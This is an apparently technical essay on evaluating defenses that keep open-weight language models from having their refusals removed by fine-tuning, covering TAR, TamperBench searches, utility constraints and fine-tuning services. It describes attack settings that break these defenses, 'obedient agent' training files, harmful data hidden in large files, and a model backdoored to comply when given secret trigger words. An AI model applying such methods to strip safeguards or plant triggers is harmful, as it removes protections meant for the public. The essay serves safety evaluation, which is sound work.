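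5. Before saying that a model has unlearned something, change the prompt format and fine-tune the model on unrelated data to see whether the knowledge returns.

Under the recommendation about range, developers can either limit their claim to the settings they have tested or keep a broad claim and search a broad range of settings. Reporting six failed attacks and claiming general resistance does not meet this recommendation.

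The recommendation about side effects came from the second public release of TAR's biosecurity model. Changing the prompt format no longer exposed the model's biosecurity knowledge, but the model had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. It also answered some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused. A search that measures only recovered biosecurity knowledge would miss both problems.

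Qi and colleagues also ask for adaptive attacks, which evaluators design around how a particular defense works. One example is their 100-step warm-up, which they arrived at by diagnosing failed attacks rather than by running a large search. This kind of diagnosis complements automated search, which covers only the settings someone thought to include.

### What an average hides

The main results table in TAR's 2024 paper reports the mean accuracy over 28 attacks. On the biosecurity questions, the mean was 31.3%, much closer to the 25% expected from guessing than to the undefended model's 70.5%. Two of the 28 attacks used LoRA, and Tamirisa and colleagues state elsewhere in the paper that TAR is not robust to them, which the table does not show.

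An invented example shows how little two successes can move such a mean. If 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 65%, the mean is

$$\frac{26\times 25 + 2\times 65}{28} = 27.9\%$$

An attacker who has read the paper would use LoRA and get 65%. If the evaluator added another 28 attacks that all failed, the mean would drop to 26.4% even though the model hadn't changed, but the maximum would still be 65%.

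Very different sets of results could produce the 31.3% mean. Four complete recoveries at 69% and 24 failures at 25% would produce it, and so would 28 attacks that each recovered six points. In a later version of the paper, the mean over 26 attacks, again including two with LoRA, is 35.2%, while the best attack reached 68%.

The mean also depends on which variants the developers tried. Qi and colleagues count 20 of the 28 biosecurity attacks as the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset, with different learning rates, optimizers, schedules, batch sizes and methods. The other eight used three other datasets. Qi and colleagues recommend accounting for such clusters when reporting an average. In the invented example, giving full-parameter training and LoRA equal weight would raise the mean from 27.9% to 45%.

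An average over individual runs still helps estimate how long an attacker would have to search. If two of 28 configurations work, an attacker choosing at random needs about 14 tries on average. That is a minor obstacle for a small model, and attackers no longer need to search once anyone publishes a working configuration.

### How TamperBench searches

TamperBench applies the worst-case standard to refusals. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other groups had released.

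Six of the attacks fine-tune on harmful data. They are full-parameter training, LoRA, training on a French translation of the data, and three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a jailbreak prompt to the training examples. Two others fine-tune on harmless text from books, to imitate accidental damage. The last, the embedding attack, optimizes the model's input vectors without changing its weights.

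All the fine-tuning attacks use 1,350 examples and share this search space:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale |
| Maximum steps | 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 |
| Schedule | Constant or cosine |
| Prompt format | Three formats |
| LoRA rank (LoRA attacks only) | 8, 16, 32 or 64 |
| LoRA $\alpha$ (LoRA attacks only) | Always twice the rank |
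| Batch size | Always 16 per processor |
| Optimizer | Always AdamW |

For each model and fine-tuning attack, a program called Optuna picks a configuration, and TamperBench trains the model with it. TamperBench then measures the attacked model's harmfulness with the StrongREJECT judge and its general ability with 560 MMLU-Pro questions. Optuna uses the harmfulness scores so far to choose a promising configuration for the next trial. After 40 trials, the evaluators discard every run in which the model lost more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score and report the most harmful of the rest.

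The search covers the possible settings fairly thinly. Without LoRA, the step counts, schedules and prompt formats make 36 combinations, so 40 trials allow about one learning rate for each. LoRA's four ranks raise the number of combinations to 144. Guided search helps by running more trials near settings that did well in earlier ones.

Optuna maximizes harmfulness alone, however, and the evaluators apply the utility constraint only when they choose the strongest attack. If destructive configurations score well on harmfulness, Optuna will sample more like them and waste trials on runs that the constraint excludes. The true maximum under the constraint may therefore be higher than the reported one. A search that included utility from the start would waste fewer trials.

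The constraint is somewhat noisy. A model that scores 45% on 560 questions has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and the allowed loss is only 4.5 points. Some runs near the limit will pass or fail by chance.

### What TamperBench found

Each of the 21 models had at least one attack that raised its harmfulness above 0.74 while meeting the constraint. Among undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters, the worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. A form of jailbreak-tuning that trains the model on conflicting objectives was the strongest attack on 14 models. Its mean score of 0.84 was only slightly above the means for plain full-parameter training and LoRA, so an attacker gains little from the more elaborate method.

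Of the five released defenses, only TAR made much difference to the worst case. CRL, which trains a model to represent harmful and harmless requests differently, had a worst-case score of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended Llama. It did better against the harmless-data attacks, averaging 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Reporting only the worst case would leave out this modest benefit against accidental damage.

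TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12. After the malicious attacks, the model it defended still refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But TAR had already reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Part of that loss occurred because the model often failed to give the letter of its answer. When Hossain and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers more leniently, the score rose to only 24%.

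The evaluators also built 21 defended models by applying seven published defenses to three base models with default settings. None withstood the whole set of attacks while preserving ability. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, yet harmfulness after malicious attacks still averaged at least 0.70. Failures of rebuilt defenses are weaker evidence than failures of official releases. The evaluators found no sign that their version of RSN-Tune worked against harmless fine-tuning, and the original code did no better. Tuning a defense's settings instead of using the defaults can also help against weaker attacks.

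A low worst-case score can reflect lower-quality harmful answers rather than a safeguard. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 0.84. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model scored lower because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

### Where to put the utility constraint

Harmfulness scores rose further, most clearly for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, when Hossain and colleagues loosened the utility constraint to allow a 20% loss of ability instead of 10%. With no constraint, the search sometimes selected models too damaged to be of much use to an attacker.

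The 10% limit is a convention, and some attackers would accept a larger loss. Reporting the maximum at several limits, as Hossain and colleagues do in an appendix, lets readers choose the limit that fits the threat they have in mind.

A relative limit also treats equally weak models differently when a defense has already damaged one of them. An unconstrained attack left Qwen3-8B at 18% on MMLU-Pro, which violates the 10% limit because the model started at 59%. An attacked TAR model at 18% satisfies the limit because TAR had already brought the model down to that level. If a score of 18% means that a model is too weak to be of much use to an attacker, that should apply to both. An absolute floor would treat them alike, but it would also let a developer pass the test by releasing a useless model. Evaluators can avoid both problems by reporting ability before the defense, after the defense and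 after the attack.

### What the search space leaves out

The table has no entry for warm-up length, although the toolkit supports warm-up and a longer warm-up was part of the change that made attacks on TAR reliable. The omission may matter little for TAR, because the search includes learning rates down to 10⁻⁶ and a constant rate of 2×10⁻⁶ also broke the TAR biosecurity model. It would matter more for a defense that fails only when training starts slowly and then takes large steps.

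Fixing the optimizer to AdamW is defensible, given the separate test of optimizers on Llama-3.1. The batch size was also fixed, but without a comparable test. Using a fixed dataset could also mean that the search missed a stronger attack, since more harmful data raised the scores in the same experiments.

The embedding attack had no sweep because one run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack. Its settings came from an earlier paper. The attack had comparatively mild effects on the seven- and eight-billion-parameter models, but the comparison is unequal because every competing attack had 40 trials.

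### Scoring the whole course of an attack

A maximum doesn't show how long a defense held. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose a score for the whole course of an attack. At step $t$, let safety $S(t)$ be the share of WMDP biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong, and let capability $K(t)$ be its mean accuracy on three general tests: MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC. The tamper resistance integral is the area under the product of the two. Dividing by the number of steps $T$ puts it on the scale of the published scores:

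$$\text{TRI}=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,K(t)\,dt$$

The evaluators estimate the area by testing the model every 100 steps. Two models might both keep a capability of 0.6 throughout a 500-step attack, while safety falls from 0.75 to 0.30 at step 400 in the first and at step 50 in the second. A test at the end would give both models the same score, but the area is 0.40 for the first and 0.21 for the second.

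Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply the measures of safety and capability at each step because a model should have both at the same time. Averaging them separately could give a high score to a model that was safe only after it had stopped working.

Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defense, ranked first of the eleven models compared, at 0.358. A Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs the model's activations during safety training, scored 0.321. The undefended Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.316, and TAR came last at 0.145.

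The product rewards a model for staying capable after an attack, which a security evaluator may not want. If an attack ruins the model, $K(t)$ collapses and the score falls, even though the attacker has gained nothing. Self-destruction defenses such as SEAM are meant to ruin the model in this way, so they would score lower on the integral when they work as intended. In discussing TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues argue instead that preserving ability after an attack is the attacker's problem. They concede that ordinary users' fine-tuned models could perform poorly if their data happened to include forbidden material.

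TAR's result also shows that the safety term can be hard to interpret. Its average safety was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly, whereas guessing would give 25%. The model was probably failing to produce recognizable answers, which is different from lacking the knowledge. A model that guessed on every test would score about 0.19 on the integral, more than TAR.

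For undefended models, the integral mostly doesn't measure resistance. Nobody had removed biosecurity knowledge from Phi-3-Mini, so the attack had no safeguard to break. A model that always answered 45% of the biosecurity questions and 65% of the general ones correctly would also score 0.358, even without an attack.

Dahlgren and Muhamed's experiments don't replace a search either, because they ran every attack for 500 steps of full-parameter training at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵. They varied only the attack data and, on one model, the batch size, yet they describe the scores as stable across configurations. Changing the batch size from 8 to 4 moved that model's score from 0.314 to 0.292. That change is more than four times the gap between LAT and the undefended Llama-3.1, so the order of those two means little. With 100 questions per test, sampling error adds more uncertainty.

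An evaluator can report the maximum and still show how attack strength depends on training time. For each number of steps $s$, they can report the most harmful result from any attack that used at most $s$ steps and met the utility constraint. If a defense forces attackers to use more steps to reach the same level of harm, this curve would shift to the right of the undefended model's curve. TamperBench already varies the number of steps from 16 to 1,024, so its trials could be used to plot such a curve, although it would need more trials at each step count.

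### Lucky winners

The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose that all 40 configurations in a search are equally good and that each measured score has random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the errors follow a bell curve, the winner's expected score is

$$\mu + 2.16\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the true value they share. With $\sigma = 0.03$, the search would overstate harmfulness by about 0.065.

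Some of the variation is real, though. If one seed produces an unusually harmful model, an attacker who gets that seed has an unusually harmful model. Only measurement errors, such as a lenient judgment on a particular answer or a lucky choice of test questions, make the winning model look more harmful than it is. Testing that model again on new questions removes this bias. Re-running the winning configuration with new seeds instead measures how often an attacker can expect the same success. TamperBench's protocol includes neither step.

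Noise of this size can't explain scores above 0.74 in models that refused most harmful requests before the attack, so it doesn't threaten TamperBench's main conclusion. It does matter for small differences. CRL's worst case of 0.87 is practically the same as the undefended model's 0.88, and the gap between 0.85 for Qwen3-4B and 0.89 for its base version could also be partly luck.

Comparisons between defenses are most biased when the searches are unequal. The highest measured score among five equally good configurations is expected to be 1.16 standard deviations above their true value, compared with 2.16 for 40 configurations. An evaluator who gives one defense five trials and another 40 will therefore tend to favor the first by one standard deviation. Equal searches inflate both scores by similar amounts, so most of the bias cancels in the comparison.

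### What a search can miss

No search covers every configuration. If a fraction $q$ of the search space contains the attacks that work best, $n$ independent random trials miss all of them with probability

$$(1-q)^n$$

The chance that 40 random trials all miss the best 5% of settings is $0.95^{40} = 0.13$. Reducing that risk to 5% takes 59 trials. If only the best 1% of settings break the defense, 40 trials miss them 67% of the time, and reducing the risk to 5% takes 299 trials.

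These figures apply to random trials. Guided search should do better when harmfulness changes smoothly with the settings, because partial successes then help it find a full one. It has no such advantage when almost every configuration fails completely and a few succeed, because the failures give no information about which settings to try next. Some of the results for RepNoise and TAR appear to fit this second pattern.

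Even a random search can be much better than a small grid. The wider sweep of RepNoise missed the learning rates that work because it tested none between 10⁻⁴ and 5×10⁻⁴. A random draw from TamperBench's range has a 23% chance of falling in that gap, so 40 draws would test about nine rates there.

The formula applies only to settings inside the search space, so a thousand trials with no warm-up provide no evidence about long warm-ups. A search over training settings also can't detect weaknesses to attacks that need no fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues found such weaknesses in defended models.

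The objection is therefore correct, but it weakens only the evidence from failed attacks. An attacker could do at least as well as the strongest attack found, so a successful attack still counts as evidence even if the search was incomplete.

Evaluators can check for signs that a search was too limited. If the best score was still rising over the last ten trials, more trials would probably raise it further. If the best learning rate lies at the edge of the range, the range is too narrow. Evaluators should also include settings known to work against similar defenses as starting points, to avoid having to rediscover them.

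### The cost of a sweep

TamperBench's main experiment used 40 trials for each pairing of eight swept attacks and 21 models, a total of 6,720 training runs. Every run also ends with two tests, which take more compute. For models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, Hossain and colleagues cut the search to 30 trials and ran only one or two attacks. Thirty random trials would all miss the best 5% of settings 21% of the time.

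Searching against a single defended model costs much less. If a search drew the six step limits equally often, 40 trials would take about 13,300 steps in total, only a third more than one of O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attacks. Based on Rosati and colleagues' figures for RepNoise, 40 attacks with 10,000 examples each would take 17 hours and cost about 24 Canadian dollars, excluding testing. But repeating O'Brien and colleagues' 17-hour attack 40 times would take four weeks on the same two processors and cost around $4,000.

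Attackers also have to search over settings, but they can share the results. Once someone publishes a configuration that breaks a released model, other attackers need only one run. The developer can't recall the weights, so the relevant search budget is that of the most persistent attacker, not the typical one.

This affects how a developer should state the attacker's limits. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with reasonable computing power and give fine-tuning for 500 steps as an example. A limit on each run doesn't limit the whole search, because 40 runs of 500 steps add up to 20,000 steps. A defense that withstands one run within the limit, but not the best of 40, protects only against attackers who stop after one run.

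Evaluators who can't afford a full sweep can still test more than one configuration. They can vary the learning rate and number of steps first, then vary other settings around the best result. They can also stop runs whose loss has exploded and test promising models on a small set of questions before running the full evaluation. Tuning the attack on an undefended copy and reusing the best settings on the defended model is riskier, because a defense can change which learning rates work. If the budget still doesn't cover the range of settings in the developer's claim, the developer should narrow the claim.

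### What to report

A reader can interpret a worst-case result only by knowing what the evaluators searched and how hard they tried. A report should therefore state:

- the range of every setting the defense claims to cover, and the values of the settings that stayed fixed
- how the search chose its configurations, how many runs it made, and their total steps and cost
- the complete configuration of the strongest attack, including the warm-up, the LoRA scaling and the training software
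- the winning attack's results on new test questions and fresh seeds, with the number of runs and successes
- general ability before the defense, after the defense and after the attack, together with the utility constraint
- the strongest result against an undefended copy after a search of the same size
- the scores of all the other runs, including failures, so that readers can judge how hard the winning configuration was to find

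## Attackers who do not control every setting

When anyone can download a model's weights, it makes sense to judge a defense by the strongest attack found in a wide search of training settings. But customers of a fine-tuning service don't have the weights, and most people who fine-tune a model aren't trying to remove its refusals. A developer can make a narrower claim about how well the defense works for these groups, because a learning rate that breaks it matters less if they can't or won't use that rate.

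### What fine-tuning services let customers set

A company that sells fine-tuning trains a private copy of its model on a customer's examples and lets the customer query the result. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) report in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that OpenAI's customers could choose only the number of epochs at the time. They found that this setting could decide whether an attack worked. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples that contained no harmful content but taught it to act as an "absolutely obedient agent". The model then gave answers with the worst harmfulness rating to 7.3% of 330 test requests after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten.

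A limit of three epochs would have weakened that attack, but it probably wouldn't have weakened one with openly harmful examples. Training on ten such examples for five epochs cost less than $0.20 and raised the rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. In an attack with 100 examples, the number of epochs made little difference. A customer could also get around the limit by copying each example several times in the file. To prevent that, the provider would have to remove duplicates or limit the total number of steps.

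Customers had more choice by 2026. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* lists the number of epochs, the batch size and a learning-rate multiplier, which scales the size of the updates. Microsoft's reference page *Create a fine-tuning job* lists the same three settings and a seed. Neither lists the optimizer, schedule or warm-up. OpenAI advises customers to start with its defaults, then add one or two epochs if the model doesn't follow the training data closely enough, and raise the multiplier if training doesn't converge. Adding epochs and raising the multiplier also tend to weaken defenses.

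OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Tessl, a software company, reported that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud platforms.

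A provider could test every combination of these settings, since four multipliers, five epoch limits and four batch sizes make only 80 configurations. But the attacker still writes the data, so the provider would have to repeat the tests with many kinds of training file.

### When the customer's task needs a higher rate

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) argued in *Antidote* that if a provider fixed the learning rate at a value where its defense holds, its fine-tuning service would often be useless, because customers' tasks need higher rates or longer training. They tested two defenses that providers apply before fine-tuning, RepNoise and Vaccine, and two that act during it, Lisa and LDIFS. Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and on refusal data while holding the weights close to their earlier values. LDIFS penalizes changes in the model's activations.

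One experiment used LoRA to train Llama-2-7B for 20 epochs on 5,000 examples, 80% of them grade-school math problems and 20% harmful. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, followed by accuracy on the math test.

| Learning rate | No defense | RepNoise | Lisa | LDIFS | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 52.8 / 4.3 | 52.5 / 4.8 | 52.3 / 4.0 | 53.2 / 4.0 | 53.5 / 4.1 |
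| 10⁻⁶ | 70.3 / 14.0 | 70.1 / 12.6 | 55.0 / 5.7 | 56.1 / 4.8 | 61.8 / 11.2 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 80.1 / 23.1 | 79.0 / 24.9 | 64.4 / 13.6 | 59.0 / 5.4 | 65.6 / 17.5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 77.8 / 21.9 | 80.2 / 23.5 | 73.2 / 21.9 | 68.5 / 6.1 | 65.3 / 16.1 |
| 10⁻³ | 79.8 / 23.3 | 75.5 / 24.7 | 77.3 / 24.7 | 78.5 / 14.1 | 68.8 / 20.4 |

Lisa and LDIFS keep harmfulness low at low learning rates, but mostly by preventing the model from learning anything, including math. Shorter training has a similar effect. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, Lisa's harmful answers rose from 54.8% after five epochs to 71.5% after ten, while math accuracy rose from 4.5% to 21.7%. A provider that stopped at five epochs would have a safer model that had not learned the customer's task.

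RepNoise is weaker evidence for a problem specific to high learning rates, because it gave almost no protection at low ones either. All the models also started with poor safety, since they answered about half of the harmful requests even at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, where training had barely changed them.

Antidote, Huang and colleagues' own defense, is applied after fine-tuning and aims to remove harmful behavior regardless of how the training produced it. It scores each weight by multiplying the weight's size by the typical size of its input on harmful examples, then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, which in this experiment were the top 5%. Antidote is less sensitive to the learning rate than the other defenses, but the share of harmful answers still rises from 53.5% to 68.8%.

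Comparing defenses at the same learning rate makes those that block learning look better than they are, so it is fairer to compare them at similar math accuracy. Antidote had 68.8% harmful answers at an accuracy of 20.4%, and Lisa had 73.2% at 21.9%. Antidote's advantage is modest, and both rates are too high to reassure a provider. Antidote also requires the provider to control the finished model, because it is applied after fine-tuning. An attacker who fine-tuned an open-weight model could skip that step.

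### Accidental damage from harmless data

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers, using the officially recommended learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ and batch size of 128. The share of test requests that got the most harmful kind of answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. With Dolly, a similar dataset, it rose from 0.6% to 12.1%.

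Qi, Zeng and colleagues also trained on Alpaca at a higher learning rate, 5×10⁻⁵, and with batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64. Higher rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, which they attribute to larger and less stable updates. Smaller batches also mean more steps per epoch, which could explain part of their effect. Alpaca has about 50,000 examples, so one epoch takes about 390 steps at batch size 128 but about 3,100 at batch size 16.

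Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, treated the problem as one of poor training settings. They varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients from several small batches before each update. They gave slower configurations extra epochs so the model could still learn the task. With the best settings on Dolly, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 4.62% of harmful requests, down from 15.96%, and its score for following instructions rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca, the share it failed to refuse fell from 18.46% to 8.08%, but the score slipped from 4.98 to 4.67.

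Those percentages come from a search for refusal phrases in the answers. When GPT-4o rated the Dolly models' answers from 1 (safest) to 5 instead, the average fell only from 1.59 to 1.34. Results are also more mixed in tests on more models and other kinds of request. The table gives percentages for ordinary settings and the best settings after training on Dolly.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | Disguised harmful requests | Score on harmless requests |
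|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.0 → 4.6 | 57.5 → 48.9 | 80.5 → 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5 → 13.3 | 83.1 → 66.7 | 88.6 → 80.0 |
| Phi-3 | 49.0 → 18.3 | 80.0 → 65.7 | 82.9 → 77.6 |

Better settings prevented much of the damage on plain requests but far less on disguised ones. The models also did somewhat worse on harmless requests, so part of the improvement may come from the models refusing more requests of all kinds.

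Kim and colleagues explain the results by proposing a "safety basin", a region around the original weights in which the model keeps refusing harmful requests. Large steps can move the weights out of this region, while ordinary abilities survive over a wider one. They tested this by adding random noise to the weights of Llama-2. With enough noise, the model stopped refusing, while its other abilities declined only slowly. Models whose weights had moved farther from the original also tended to give more harmful answers.

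With LoRA, 3.7% of answers to plain requests were unsafe, slightly fewer than with full-parameter training at the best settings. LoRA's gentle start helped attackers break TAR, but small changes to the weights protect refusals when nobody is trying to remove them.

The lowest figure on Dolly, apart from versions that sacrificed instruction-following, was 2.70%, from a method that keeps a running average of the weights:

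$$\bar\theta_t = \mu\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\mu)\,\theta_t$$

Kim and colleagues say this average preserves the original model's safety. But with $\mu = 0.25$, the value they found best, the original weights would contribute less than a millionth of the average after ten steps. So the formula alone can't explain the result, and the code may differ from it.

Other studies complicate the advice to use large batches and few epochs. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) used 100 examples from Dolly, picked because they were unusual. Harmfulness peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20 instead of falling steadily as batches grew. Harmfulness plateaued at learning rates above 5×10⁻⁵, which supports the advice to keep the rate low. Fraser and colleagues cite conflicting results on epochs. One group found slightly less harm after five epochs than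 after one, while another found that harm generally grew with training.

Deliberately chosen examples can also make an attack hard to distinguish from an accident. A customer could upload harmless text selected to do as much damage as possible, and it would contain nothing that an ordinary data filter is designed to reject.

### Measuring the risk of accidents

When fine-tuning causes harm by accident, the average over the settings people actually use is more relevant than the strongest attack, but it can hide a small number of bad failures. Suppose 98% of customers get a model with a harmfulness score of 0.03 and 2% get one with a score of 0.80. The average is only 0.045, even though one customer in 50 is running a dangerous model.

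*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes a standard between the average and the worst case. It trains a model under a limit on how often safety gets worse, instead of adding an average safety loss to the training objective. The same idea could apply to users' settings. If $D$ describes how often customers choose each configuration, and $\varphi$ is again the most harm the developer will accept, the claim would be

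$$P_{c\sim D}\big(h(c)>\varphi\big)\le \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the share of customers for whom the developer will tolerate a failure. A provider could estimate this from its own records of training jobs. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no such records, and would have to guess $D$ from published recipes and software defaults.

This standard doesn't suit deliberate attacks, because an attacker will search for the configurations that make up the small share $\delta$ instead of drawing one at random from $D$.

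### Claims with a stated limit

A developer can make a limited claim about deliberate attacks, similar to the TL-15 rating for safes. That rating limits the burglar's tools and time, and the tester is supposed to try as hard as possible within those limits. A claim about resistance to harmful fine-tuning could likewise limit the data, the settings and the number of steps, but the evaluator should still search for the strongest attack within those limits.

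The limits also have to match constraints that real attackers face. A fine-tuning service can limit steps, charge for every retry or close a suspicious account, but no one can enforce a 64-step limit on a downloaded model. A developer could still argue that a defense that works only within such a limit makes attacks harder for the average attacker. Qi and colleagues accept that this may have some value, even if the defense does nothing against the strongest attack.

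Hossain and colleagues used TamperBench to test a limited claim of this kind. They weakened their LoRA attack by capping it at 64 steps and making only 2% of its data harmful, because several defenses were designed for weaker attackers. At batch size 16 on one processor, the attack uses at most 1,024 examples, about 20 of them harmful.

The small share of harmful data probably weakens this attack more than the step limit does. Qi, Zeng and colleagues raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to 50% in only five steps, because all ten of their examples were harmful and every step used all ten. A provider that relied on the weaker test would therefore have to keep harmful examples out of customers' files.

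In 2023, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 21 of 100 harmful answers in one attack file, and the company's fine-tuning service accepted the whole file. GPT-4 flagged all 100 when the researchers used it as a judge, so better filters were possible. But it flagged none of the ten "obedient agent" examples, which contained nothing overtly harmful.

A provider can also test each model after training and refuse to deploy any that fail, but attackers can evade this check too. Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with three secret words. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful test requests without the secret words and 63.3% with them.

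### Default defenses against tuned attacks

TamperBench's main comparison tested tuned attacks against defenses rebuilt with default settings. A developer could reasonably call this unfair, since defaults chosen for one model may work poorly for another.

Hossain and colleagues tested this with two defenses, Booster and a version of TAR, on three eight-billion-parameter models. They first searched for the strongest weakened attack on each undefended model, then ran 30 trials to find the defense settings that best resisted it. Finally, they searched again for attacks on the tuned model, using both the weakened attack and the full one. This last search matters because a defense tuned against one fixed attack may fail against similar ones.

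The table gives the harmfulness scores they highlight for the weakened attack.

| Model | Defense | Default settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Tuning also reduced the loss of general ability caused by the defense in five of the six combinations of model and defense. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 14 points with its default settings and by 8 with tuned settings. An evaluator who tested only the defaults would have rejected a defense that works quite well on Qwen3-8B against a weak attacker.

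The objection doesn't show that either defense can withstand a strong attacker. Under the full LoRA attack, every version scored at least 0.82, whether tuned or not. The defense search targeted the weakened attack, so settings chosen to resist the full attack might do a little better. Thirty trials is also few for Booster, which has twelve settings to search. But the gap between 0.07 and 0.82 is so large that success against the weakened attack is very little evidence of success against the full one.

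Default settings can also make a defense's central idea look more damaging than it is. CTRL, which rewrites training data into more predictable text, was one of the defenses that badly damaged the Llama models' general ability. Hossain and colleagues had already cut its training from 50 epochs to 5 because the longer run made the model forget too much. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same mix of data without any rewriting, its general ability collapsed in much the same way. The damage therefore more likely came from the training settings or the data than from the rewriting.

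### Who should tune what

The order of events in a real attack suggests a fair division of the tuning. The developer of an open-weight model chooses the defense settings $d$ before release and can't change them afterwards. The attacker then picks a configuration $c$ with full knowledge of the released model. Leaving out the utility constraint for simplicity, the developer wants to reach

$$\min_{d}\;\max_{c\in C}\; h(d,c)$$

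The developer, or an evaluator acting for the developer, should therefore tune the defense separately for each model, using attacks from the whole range $C$ that the claim covers. The tuning should also account for the loss of general ability, which Hossain and colleagues left out of their search for defense settings. The evaluator should then freeze the model and start a new search for attacks. Real attackers act after the defense is fixed, so tuning it again after the final attack search would make it look stronger than it is.

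For a fine-tuning service, the provider also chooses $C$. It can lower the maximum learning rate or the number of steps until attacks fail, as long as customers can still train useful models. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten "obedient agent" examples. The model then complied with 45.8% of harmful requests under ordinary settings and none under the best settings they found, with an instruction-following score of 3.03 in both cases. This suggests that a provider could prevent some attacks by imposing safer settings, though an attacker with the weights would have no reason to use them.

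When a fine-tuning service doesn't let customers choose the optimizer or warm-up length, an evaluator would waste effort searching over those settings. Most of the search should go into the training file, which is the main thing customers still control. The evaluator should try openly harmful examples, harmless-looking examples that teach obedience, small amounts of harmful text hidden in a large file, and files with secret trigger words.
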